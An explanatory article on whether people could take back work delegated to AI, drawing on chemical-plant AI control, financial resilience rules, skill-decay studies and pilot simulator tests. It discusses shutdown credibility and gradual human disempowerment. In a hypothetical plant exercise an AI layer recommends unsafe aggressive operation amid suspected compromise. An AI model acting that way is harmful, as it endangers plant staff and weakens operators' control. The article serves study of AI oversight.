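# Retained human fallback competence as a test of safe delegation to AI

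## What does the fallback test ask, and what counts as passing it?

A distillation column in a chemical plant separates a liquid mixture by boiling it and drawing off its components at different heights. Its temperatures, pressures and flows have to stay within limits around the clock. In most plants, operators choose the settings from a control room and conventional software makes the fine adjustments, but a few companies have begun to leave the choice to AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *proving human fallback before ai runs the system* describes a 35-day field test in which the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a learning system control a plant unit by itself. Suppose such a system stopped in the middle of a night shift. Could the people on site keep the unit stable? How soon would they have it under control, and how long could they keep running it?

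The fallback test consists of asking those questions about any work that people have handed to AI. Under its proposed safety line, delegation stops being safe once humans could no longer do the work without the AI. The test combines a forum proposal for chemical plants, the rules under which British financial firms must prepare for disruption, and arguments about how humanity might gradually lose control of its affairs without any revolt by machines. Critics dispute whether the line is in the right place, but they can only debate this properly if the test is precise.

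### The parts of the test

A *delegated function* is a piece of work with a required result, such as keeping a chemical unit stable, that people have handed to an automated system. *Withdrawal* means the loss or deliberate switching-off of that system for any reason, including one unrelated to the plant. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI, describes how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, although both still worked. The public one, Claude Fable 5, came back worldwide on July 1, nineteen days later. It had been out for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few customers can have built anything vital on it, and the same order after three years of use would have been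 a much harder test.

*Fallback competence* is the ability of the available people to perform the function with the tools they have left after the AI is withdrawn. A retired engineer who remembers the equipment well but lives four hours away does not count as available. According to the forum post, the tools left to petrochemical operators would typically include control displays, hardwired alarms, emergency stops, piping diagrams and written procedures. The operators would lose the AI's suggested settings, its sorting of alarms by urgency and its maintenance forecasts.

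A second AI system might take over from the first. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on AI in regulated finance, Shelby (2026) calls a dependency on AI "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or supplier, "degradable" if the service could fall back on a manual process or a fixed set of rules, and "irreducible" if it has no viable fallback. Of these options, only the manual process exercises human competence. A bank that swaps one supplier's model for another keeps its service running but doesn't learn whether its staff could do the work without AI.

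The *minimum service level* is the lowest output or quality at which the function still prevents serious harm. *Takeover time* runs from withdrawal until people reach that level, and *endurance* is how long they can hold it without the system. In notation that is this reference's own, let withdrawal happen at time zero and let s(t) be the service that people deliver t hours later. Write m for the minimum service level, T for the longest takeover time the function permits, and E for the endurance it requires. The function passes if

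s(t) ≥ m for every t from T to T + E.

Take a permitted takeover time of half an hour and a required endurance of 72 hours. A crew that stabilises the column in 20 minutes but has nobody to relieve it after 40 hours fails. So does a crew that needs 50 minutes and could then carry on for a week, although that crew would pass if the column could safely wait an hour. A crew that has the column at 60% of normal output within 25 minutes, and keeps it there for four days, passes as long as m is no higher than 60%. Nobody has to match the machine. (Real functions usually have several requirements at once, on safety, quality and volume, and then the condition has to hold for each.)

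The condition sets no minimum for s(t) before T, so something else has to prevent harm until then. Chemical plants have emergency shutdown valves and safety-instrumented systems, which are separate devices that trip on physical conditions such as excess pressure. They can bring a unit to a safe state within seconds or tens of seconds, whatever the AI is doing. A function without such protection needs a much shorter T.

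Those same devices show how much the test's result depends on m, the minimum. If the minimum for a chemical unit is "no dangerous release", a safe shutdown meets it, and the operators need little skill beyond leaving the unit off. If a hospital needs what the unit makes, the minimum has to include some production, and the operators must be able to run the unit. A hospital ward can't simply be shut down. Two inspectors could therefore agree on every fact about a plant and still disagree on whether it passes, because they disagree about which harms count. Whoever applies the test should set m before seeing the result.

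British financial regulation already uses a measure similar to these quantities. As Shelby explains, regulators require firms to name their important business services, set an "impact tolerance" for each (the most disruption to it that would be tolerable), and show that they can stay within it under severe but plausible conditions. The regime reached its steady state during 2025 and covers AI like any other technology. Shelby objects that a tolerance measured only in hours of outage misses the way AI tends to fail. A credit-scoring model can keep producing scores promptly while the scores get worse, so that the service is "continuously available and continuously wrong". In the fallback test, time zero therefore comes only when somebody notices the problem and withdraws the system. Before then, competent operators can help only if they are the ones who notice it.

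### A 72-hour proposal for chemical plants

The forum post contains the most concrete version of the test. Its author observes that governance documents contain promises of human oversight and kill switches but rarely address the question: "could this institution run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week?" An institution that can demonstrate this ability has what the author calls proof-of-control. The evidence would be how long staff take to reach safe manual control, their error rate without AI, and the share of them who have taken part in AI-off drills.

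The post's example of a takeover target is that a unit should be demonstrably stable, within prescribed limits and without AI, inside 30 minutes. That would be T, and the 72 hours roughly correspond to E. The post does not derive either number, and neither could suit every function. Half an hour is too long for a patient on a ventilator, but a payroll office can wait for days. The June 2026 withdrawal also lasted nineteen days, far longer than 72 hours. Other sectors can still adopt the requirement to state a time and a duration. The phrase "this week" is also useful because it ties the answer to the institution's current staff rather than the staff it had when the emergency plan was written.

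Most of the post concerns *manual reversion*, the switch from automated to human operation, whether in an emergency or as an exercise. The author wants plants to write down its triggers in advance. Some concern the AI itself, such as corrupted inputs or control actions that start to oscillate. Others are physical, such as a confirmed leak or a pressure close to the point where the safety system would trip. The rest require judgement, such as when an operator sees the AI's advice conflict with the instruments or the security team suspects an intrusion. Any one of these would be enough to restrict the AI to giving advice or to switch it off. If the AI degrades silently, the problem Shelby describes, the judgement triggers are especially important because they may be the only ones that fire.

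A trigger is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. Under this proposal, console operators could declare an AI emergency without waiting for a distant AI team. Shift supervisors would decide how long the AI stays off, perhaps 24 to 72 hours, and when to give up on manual operation and shut the unit down. Cybersecurity staff would contain and investigate the fault but could not veto urgent safety decisions.

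The conditions for bringing the AI back are the least obvious part of the scheme and arguably the best. Engineers would first have to find the root cause, check the data and models, and put the return through formal change control. The AI would then return only as an adviser, while staff kept running the unit by hand and compared their own decisions with its recommendations. Managers would watch whether staff could still correctly disagree with the AI. Staff would therefore get practice at the end of an outage. Without such a rule, people would be inclined to switch everything back on as fast as possible after a stressful three days.

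The post ends with an exercise on a high-pressure distillation column. For about three years, an AI layer has set the column's targets and sorted its alarms, with good results. It then begins to recommend more aggressive operation, the column oscillates, alarms conflict, and the security team reports suspicious behaviour in the AI's software environment. Operators declare an emergency and switch the AI off, leaving the shutdown system armed. They lose the dashboard that summarised the column's safety margins, and alarms now arrive unsorted. Newer staff are unsure what settings are normal for manual operation, coordination with neighbouring units slows, and one junior operator realises that they have only learned about running the column without the optimiser from training slides. The participants had assumed they would need 15 to 30 minutes, but the author suggests it could take considerably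 longer.

The author states that the exercise is hypothetical. It involved no real column or participants, so it supplies no evidence that takeover times have grown anywhere. The author also concedes that no sector-wide study of AI in petrochemicals has quantified the loss of manual skill. The exercise is better read as a script that a real plant could run. It shows which observations would count against a plant, such as a missing summary of safe limits or a shift made up entirely of people who learned the job with the AI on.

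### Why the loss of fallback might mark a safety line

People depend on many useful technologies, and few would call that unsafe in itself. The case for treating AI differently starts from the off switch. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that turning off a dangerous AI often works. But if finance, medicine or logistics runs on the system, turning it off also causes damage, and the people with the power to do it come under pressure to leave it running. An organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to shut the system down and still decide that the damage would be too great. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore focus on whether delegation remains "reversible in practice", and give little weight to a nominal right to withdraw it.

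Besides helping to keep plants running, the fallback test matters for the many AI safety plans that include shutting a system down if it misbehaves. Each function that fails the test makes a shutdown more disruptive, and if the disruption would be severe enough, the plan is no longer credible. Sienicki and Sienicki list retained human expertise, independent backup systems and rehearsed transition procedures among the things that reduce this disruption. They also set out six factors that shape the capacity to intervene, including how far important functions depend on the system and how much independent fallback exists, but they give the factors no weights or scale. Their analysis therefore supports keeping some fallback but doesn't establish how much a regulator should require.

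The slower version of the worry concerns whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control of their future even if no AI plots against them and AI's abilities never jump suddenly. *Gradual disempowerment* is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and government.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and boycotting. They put more weight on the systems' need for human labour and thought, which people rarely notice. Consumers can reliably buy coffee because they have money, which they get mainly by doing useful work. (Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US output for over a century.) Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States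 that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less and tend to answer to them less, which Kulveit and colleagues treat as a preview of what could happen when systems need people less.

If AI does the work more cheaply, that need fades. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Fixing one problem can cause another. A government might tax AI profits and distribute them to people who have lost their wages, but those people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Eventually, humanity can't command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe even if each AI system does what its operators ask, and they add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the argument,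 placing it among scenarios that assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

The fallback test catches less of this drift than it may seem to. The leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from being needed, and workers whose jobs an AI already does have none to gain by striking, even if they remember how to do the work. A society could therefore drill its reserve operators every month, pass the test in every sector, and still drift in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear. Retained competence does preserve the option of going back. Without it, even a government with the will and the votes to take a function away from AI would have nobody to perform it.

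Failing the test is also far less serious than "permanent disempowerment", which Sienicki and Sienicki reserve for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. A refinery whose operators cannot run it by hand has a serious problem, but it may be able to retrain them. Failing the test is an early warning, and its value depends on how hard competence is to rebuild.

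### Neighbouring abilities that the test does not measure

The legal authority to stop an AI system is the easiest thing to mistake for fallback competence, because laws and procedures mention it most. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Even a complete set of such rules would govern the moment when the AI is withdrawn, whereas fallback competence concerns the hours and days afterward. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that addresses the harm a stop could cause.

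Shelby's rule is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The manual route needs staff who can work without the AI and who do so often enough to stay able. *Shadow capacity* is the people, training, tools and procedures that an organisation keeps ready for work a machine normally does. Shelby gives the example of a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions, with a staffed contact centre behind it. The firm is safe enough on the day it installs the assistant, but later cost cuts could leave the contact centre too small to absorb the calls, and no one could tell this from the assistant's own performance.

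*Oversight competence* is the ability to judge and correct a system's work, which is separate from the ability to do that work. A supervisor may see that an AI is pushing a column too hard, and order it to stop, without being able to run the column. An operator who excels at the manual controls may not know whether the AI's plan for six connected units is sound. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) treats human capability as a set of components, including execution and oversight, that need not rise and fall together. The forum post sometimes conflates these two. It proposes tracking how often humans overrule the AI as one sign of drift, but that rate is better evidence about oversight than about whether anyone could run the plant for three days.

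The distinction also limits what the test demands. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes "governable dependence" as an aim: people may rely on AI as long as the dependence is observable, suits their role, and leaves intact the human capacities that the role still needs. The framework doesn't specify which capacities those are. The fallback test is stricter because it always requires one in particular, people's ability to perform the function themselves.

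Competence can be missing because people lost it or because they never had it. *Deskilling* is when a person or organisation loses a skill through disuse. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations tend to expect the old abilities to return when they remove an AI system, but may find that skilled staff and unwritten know-how have gone. *Never-skilling* is when newcomers fail to acquire a skill because a machine already does the work that would have taught it. The junior operator in the distillation exercise is an example. Never-skilling can start before the machine does the work well because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, the mere expectation of automation gives firms and individuals less reason to invest in training.

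Comparing the same operators before and after the AI arrives would detect deskilling but miss never-skilling, because operators hired afterwards have no earlier performance to compare. A plant can also pass the test for years because of a few veterans' skills, then fail soon after they retire, even if the technology hasn't changed.

Nor does a pass last by itself. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models fallback skill as a stock that practice builds up and disuse wears down. In its basic version, people learn from a case only when they work on it themselves and the AI would have got it wrong. Let π be the AI's failure rate, φ the speed at which people learn from such cases, and γ the speed at which unused skill erodes. If h is the share of cases that people work themselves, skill grows in proportion to φπh and shrinks in proportion to γ(1 − h). It holds steady when the two are equal, which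 gives

h = γ / (φπ + γ).

If people gain and lose skill at the same rate, an AI that fails in half of all cases requires them to work two thirds of the cases themselves to keep their skill. The share rises to 91% if the AI fails in one case in ten, and to 99% if it fails in one in a hundred. A better AI therefore makes human skill harder to maintain, and as the failure rate approaches zero, so does the share of cases that can be delegated. The model's own example is radiology, where it implies that a department would have to keep the AI out of the decision in more than nine cases in ten to preserve unaided reading.

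These figures follow from assumed rates, and they depend heavily on how much people learn from checking AI answers that turn out to be right. *The Institutional Window* also considers the possibility that people learn something from these checks. If they learn half as much from them as from the AI's mistakes, the 99% in the last example falls to about 66%. That is still a heavy burden, but it would let a department delegate about a third of its cases.

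## Why do plant operators lose the ability to run what a machine runs for them?

Chemical plants and refineries used automatic control for decades before they adopted AI, so they are a natural place to look for evidence that people lose skills they no longer use. The basic device is the control loop. If a sensor in a distillation column reads 82 degrees when the target is 80, the controller closes a steam valve slightly, reads the temperature again and makes another correction, day and night. The standard PID controller calculates each correction from the size of the error, how much error has built up and how fast the error is changing. Many plants add advanced process control, software that predicts how the process will respond and sends new targets to the loops.

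Operators watch the readings and intervene when the control loops can't handle a disturbance, which can be as minor as a rain shower. Yokogawa (2022), announcing the results of its 35-day AI field test, explains that experienced operators often have to halt the automatic control and change the settings themselves when the air temperature suddenly changes. To do this well, they need to know how far to move a valve and how long to wait for the effect before moving it again.

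### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of how operators lose this ability, starts with the engineers who design the controls. A designer who considers operators unreliable will try to remove them, but designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble. Designers also leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate, which are often the hardest. In addition, operators have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

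Bainbridge cites several studies in which operators moved a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to the new level, while with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. She argues that an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine do this work may have become inexperienced again. If the readings start to swing when they take over, they can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or they turned the valve too far. People usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so operators whose skills have declined face a job that demands more skill than usual.

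Knowledge of the plant fades for a similar reason. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern about never-skilling, though she did not use the word. The concern was that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

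Even a skilled operator needs time to learn what a plant is doing before taking over. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has had no such preparation. The forum proposal for chemical plants sets a takeover target of 30 minutes, but practised operators could spend most of that time getting to know a plant that was running normally.

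Operators struggle to monitor automation for long. In vigilance experiments, which test how long people can watch for rare events, even highly motivated people could pay effective attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good controller can also hide a developing fault. If a pipe slowly blocks, the controller opens a valve wider, and the reading stays on target until the valve can open no further.

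Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where managers would find that laughable, she wanted simulator practice instead. A simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately, and nobody can program a simulator with unforeseen faults. She thought the plants that rarely need human intervention might need to spend the most on training.

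Bainbridge's contrast between experienced and inexperienced operators came from studies of people at work on a process, and the half-hour limit on attention came from experiments. But she offered no comparable measurement to show that years of monitoring an automated process turn an experienced operator into an inexperienced one. She inferred this from the general tendency of skills to fade with disuse. Her discussion of operators' attitudes included an anecdote about a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Her argument is persuasive, but she did not indicate how fast the skills are lost or how much practice would prevent the loss.

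### Two weeks without practice

Annette Kluge, a psychologist at Ruhr University Bochum, and her colleagues have since measured how quickly people forget a plant procedure. Their simulated plant separates waste water into fresh water and gas. Participants start it up in 13 steps, such as opening a valve to a set flow, waiting until a tank holds 200 litres and opening the next valve. They have three or four minutes, and the main score is the amount of purified gas they produce.

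Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, ran three experiments with 80 engineering students each and analysed the results of 226 of them. The students, all new to the task, had to reach a minimum output without help during a two-hour training session, and they operated the plant again two weeks later. In the first experiment, the steps never changed. In the second, the final steps depended on a temperature reading, and in the third, participants had to carry out another short sequence alongside the main one.

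One week after training, three of the four groups in each experiment had a refresher session of about half an hour. One group started up the plant four times and could consult the manual. Another made one attempt, as a test, after reading that a small town depended on them for its water. The third did computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a sequence, without running the plant. The fourth group had no refresher, and its average output fell from 337 litres to 83 in the first experiment, from 396 to 19 in the second and from 490 to 44 in the third. The table gives each group's average output, in litres, on the first attempt after the gap.

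| Refresher | Fixed steps | Steps that depend on a reading | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 19 | 44 |
| Four start-ups with the manual | 207 | 106 | 294 |
| One start-up as a test | 135 | 160 | 159 |
| Exercises without the plant | 113 | 1 | 157 |

Repeated practice produced the highest output in two of the three experiments. The single test produced more in the second, but that difference could easily be chance. Across all three experiments combined, people who had practised made the fewest mistakes. Frank and Kluge still suggest that the test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, although the practice and test sessions both lasted about half an hour in their experiments. The exercises would be the easiest refresher for a plant to put online, but people who did them in the second experiment produced almost no output.

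The falls in output overstate the loss of skill, partly because Frank and Kluge compared each person's best training run with their first attempt after the gap. Another reason is that gas comes out only once someone completes the last steps, so a participant who gets stuck near the end can score zero despite remembering most of the procedure. Mistakes rose less sharply than output fell. In the first experiment, people without a refresher went from making 11% of the possible mistakes to 53%, while those who had practised went from 20% to 26%.

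A crew that has to take over for real will also be under pressure. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, gave 76 students the fixed start-up and the same two-week gap. Just before the final test, about half of them had to go through a mock job interview and do mental arithmetic in front of two unresponsive judges. The stress didn't reduce the students' output, but it made them worse at their second task, reporting a tank's level every 50 seconds. Practice mattered more than stress, as students who had repeated the start-up during the gap produced about 267 litres on their first attempt, and the others about 138.

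By the third attempt, Kluge and colleagues no longer found a reliable difference between the groups. Each attempt lasted at most three minutes, so the unpractised students caught up within about ten minutes. If a function allows a few failed attempts, a short lapse in practice may add little to takeover time. But a crew starting up a real chemical unit can't assume that a first failure will be harmless.

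Unlike these students, real operators have years of experience, which should slow the forgetting, but automation may also leave them without practice for years. Frank and Kluge caution that they studied only novices and gaps of a few weeks. According to Ruhr University Bochum's (2022) summary of a wider review of this research, people with more experience, motivation and cognitive ability tend to retain complex skills for longer, and even minor refreshers help. *What should I do now?*, a study closer to real work, tested a virtual-reality refresher on 24 trainee chemical technicians and found fewer errors and faster responses in emergency scenarios. It also reports that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

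### Longer gaps

For gaps in practice of months or years, researchers have mostly had to rely on studies of other kinds of work. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles. Average performance had fallen by 0.01 standard deviations immediately after training and by 1.4 after more than a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after such a gap performs worse than about 92% of people fresh from training.

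In this analysis, performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks requiring accuracy than on those requiring speed. This is a concern for control rooms, where diagnosing a fault is cognitive work and a wrong answer can be dangerous. Performance also declined more on artificial tasks than on natural ones, which is a reason to be careful with results from a simulated plant.

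Later work makes the size of the loss less certain. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis, found an average d of only −0.38 across 111 effects. For gaps in practice of more than a day, d ranged from −0.24 to −0.84, but the loss did not grow steadily with the length of the gap. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) gathered 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. It criticises earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, most of them with short gaps, and for not treating the length of the gap as a continuous variable.

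Few researchers doubt that unused skills fade, but an inspector would have to test a crew to find out how much competence remains. The inspector couldn't estimate it from the months since the crew last ran a unit by hand and an average rate of decline. These studies also don't give a value for the steady rate of erosion that *The Institutional Window* assumes in its model of fallback skill.

### The work that AI took over

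In the Japanese field test, the AI took over work that ordinary automation had left to people. JSR's column separated two substances with similar boiling points. The liquid had to stay at the right level and the product within its quality limits, while the column used as much waste heat as possible. PID and advanced process control could not manage all of this at once, so operators chose the valve positions and entered them by hand.

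Yokogawa's system learned to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour the ones that score well. It trained where its mistakes could do no damage, on a simulator the engineers had built from the plant's design data. The engineers then checked its decisions against past and live data, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. From January 17 to February 21, 2022, it controlled the real column for 840 hours, and the staff basically only had to monitor it.

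The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of a year. ENEOS Materials, the new owner of that part of JSR's business, then formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) describes this as the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. It reports that the system stayed stable while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, used 40% less steam than manual control and ended the need for operators to enter settings by hand. The companies reporting these results have an obvious interest in them.

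Cases like this one make Bainbridge's problem worse. She noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. The weaknesses of the old automation on JSR's column had a similar benefit because they gave operators a reason to work the valves, and the AI removes that reason. Yokogawa says the AI improves safety because highly experienced operators no longer have to control the column by hand around the clock, which lightens their load and prevents errors. That may well be true for as long as the AI works. The company also describes a milder arrangement, in which the AI only suggests settings, and lists as a benefit that differences in operators' proficiency will disappear, though the differences would presumably return as soon as the suggestions stopped.

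The AI may not be the main cause of the loss, though. JSR's head of production technology, Masataka Masutani, spoke in 2022 of an ageing workforce and a shortage of replacements, and in 2023 of experienced staff retiring. They would have taken their skills with them anyway. But without the AI, the company would have had to train successors to keep the column running, and with it that training is easier to postpone. The company could also lose the ability to oversee the AI, because the veterans helped judge how well it worked. If the company wants to replace the model in ten years, it may have few operators left who know the column well enough to assess the new one.

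### Stopping a plant and running it

The engineers at the JSR plant kept several protections outside the AI, including the existing interlocks, which prevent equipment from starting unless certain conditions hold. The AI worked through the plant's usual production control system, which operated alongside emergency shut-off devices and fire protection. The companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa does not report how long operators would have needed to take back control of the column, or whether they practised doing so.

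Shut-off devices can stop a column but can't restart it, and restarting is also dangerous. Kluge and colleagues cite a warning that the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board issued in August 2017 to plants that had shut down for Hurricane Harvey. The board said that a restart requires more care than normal running because many activities happen at once and operators run many of the automatic systems by hand. Even a plant whose minimum service level is "no dangerous release" therefore needs fallback competence if it is to reopen before its AI is back.

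Bainbridge thought that where shutdown is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. People need the skill to take over when a process has to keep running, and her example was an aircraft in flight. Some failures unfold within a few seconds, too fast for an operator to understand them in time, however much they practice. For those she wanted reliable automatic protection at whatever cost. If engineers couldn't provide it and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she concluded that nobody should build the plant.

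No published study appears to have measured deskilling in a plant that AI controls. Bainbridge's argument and the experiments on students give good reason to expect it, but they don't show how a veteran at ENEOS Materials would handle the column after four years of monitoring, or how a recruit who had never set the valves would handle it. The company could probably find out at modest cost, because the engineers already built a simulator of the column to train the AI. The company could time operators, including new recruits, on that simulator with the AI switched off, and repeat the test every year.

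## How much manual flying skill have airline pilots kept?

Researchers have put experienced airline pilots in simulators, switched off the automation and scored how well they flew. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial on the operators of an AI-controlled plant. Aviation should be one of the easier fields in which to preserve fallback competence, because airlines test their pilots regularly and have realistic simulators, and most of the pilots in these studies learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. Pilots also need less endurance than a plant crew, because they only have to fly by hand until the aircraft lands.

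### What each system takes over

An airliner's automation consists of several systems, and pilots can switch off most of them separately. The *autopilot* moves the controls that steer the aircraft, and the *autothrottle* sets the engines' thrust. The *flight director* calculates which control inputs the flight needs and displays them, but doesn't make them itself. A pilot flying by hand with the flight director on only has to follow the display. With it off, the pilot is flying on *raw data*, and has to read speed, height and heading from the instruments and decide what to do about them.

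The *flight management computer* handles navigation. Before departure, the pilots enter the route as a series of points, with a course, altitude and speed for each stage. The computer then tracks the aircraft's position, detects when it reaches each point and directs it to the next, while a map display shows the aircraft's progress. Without the computer, pilots can navigate by radio beacons on the ground, called VOR stations, but they have to tune in each one, set the course, and keep track of where they are and what comes next. Another system monitors the instruments and engines, warns of failures and often recommends a remedy.

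Switching off the autopilot and flight director therefore mainly tests whether a pilot can scan the instruments and handle the controls, while switching off the flight management computer or the failure warnings tests whether the pilot can keep track of the flight and reason about it.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested both kinds of skill in 16 pilots who were flying the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. They had flown an average of 17,844 hours, including 623 in the past year. All 16 said they had practised raw-data flying and VOR navigation a great deal in their primary training. To maintain their skills, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two did so with all the aids off. None practised navigating by VOR without the computer's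 course to refer to.

The pilots flew into Memphis, an airport new to most of them, with a copilot who carried out routine tasks but offered no advice. In the hand-eye tests, the route stayed programmed in the flight management computer. The pilots followed it with the autopilot, by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, and by hand using raw data. Straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude counted as an error, as did drifting so far off course that the course needle reached the end of its scale.

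On arrival, pilots missed 2% of their assigned altitudes with the autopilot and 10% in each hand-flown condition. They missed 8% of assigned speeds with the autopilot, 23% with the flight director and 15% on raw data. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a study of 16 pilots could easily miss a real difference. On the approach, the few pilots who drifted off the correct path noticed quickly and broke off the landing.

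The pilots had more trouble in the missed approach, the busy climb that follows an abandoned landing. They missed 38% of assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 6% in the other. The paper's table lists the 38% under raw data, but its text lists it under flying with the flight director. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-eye skills were rusty but largely intact.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. When they had to fly the arrival, approach and missed approach without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 made no significant error. Fifteen tuned the VOR station correctly and 15 reached it, so nearly all of them still knew how to use the equipment. But four failed to descend to an altitude they had read from the chart and said aloud. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Three went below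 the lowest altitude the procedure allowed. Pilots made the serious errors when they didn't go back to the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next, which the computer normally does for them.

For the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the failure warnings and introduced three faults. The pilot's own altimeter lagged, their own heading indicator was skewed, and a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots gave each response.

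| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Strayed or came close to a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Airspeed | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed the faults, but many handled them badly. Five pilots failed to check the other altimeters in the cockpit, which were correct, and all five strayed from their altitude. With the airspeed fault, 15 pilots trusted the false reading until the stick shaker went off. The stick shaker rattles the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two warnings before they sorted out the problem, and the other half had four to thirteen.

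Seven pilots had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, and they did no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, an airline could truthfully record that its pilots had practised for instrument failures even if some of them could not handle an unfamiliar one.

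### Why control skills lasted better

Casner and colleagues drew on an older experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly proficiently on instruments, had them stop flying altogether and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had completed, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. Mengelkoch and colleagues advised thorough initial training and then occasional practice for hand-eye skills, but frequent practice for cognitive skills, however well people first learned them.

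Taken alone, the 747 experiment could simply mean that the pilots did best at what they practised most. Many sometimes flew by hand, and none navigated by VOR. But hardly any practised on raw data, and they still flew reasonably well that way. Mengelkoch and colleagues' pilots had stopped practising entirely, so unequal practice during the gap can't explain why their cognitive skills faded more. Arthur and colleagues' review of skill decay across many kinds of work found the same pattern.

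Pilots who let the computer navigate might stay in practice by following its work closely. To see whether they did, an experimenter asked them roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the immediate task, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director and 7% when they flew by hand on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76).

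Casner and colleagues think that pilots who pay attention to the automation keep their cognitive skills and that those whose minds wander lose them. If they are right, watching a machine work correctly can count as practice, a possibility that makes a large difference in *The Institutional Window*'s model of fallback skill. But the evidence is weak. With 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers also measured wandering thoughts and errors in the same session, so for some pilots a bad day may have caused both. Even if attention does preserve skill, it is hard to sustain, as Bainbridge pointed out about plant operators.

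The experiment had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. It also tested pilots who had once learned to fly without the aids. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand-eye skills may not hold if airlines and flying schools put less emphasis on basic flying. Pilots would then fail to learn the skills in the first place (never-skilling) rather than lose them later (deskilling).

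### Rusty or unsafe?

Two other studies are less reassuring about hand-eye skills. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fare airline who had all just passed their annual licence check. Each flew an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. The cloud was lower than forecast, so they had to abandon the landing and climb away on one engine.

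Examiners rated 78% of the pilots as flying to the standard the airline wanted. They rated the other 22% as tolerable but weak, which meant the aircraft was not necessarily in danger but the flying was not an example to follow. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and almost always agreed with the first.

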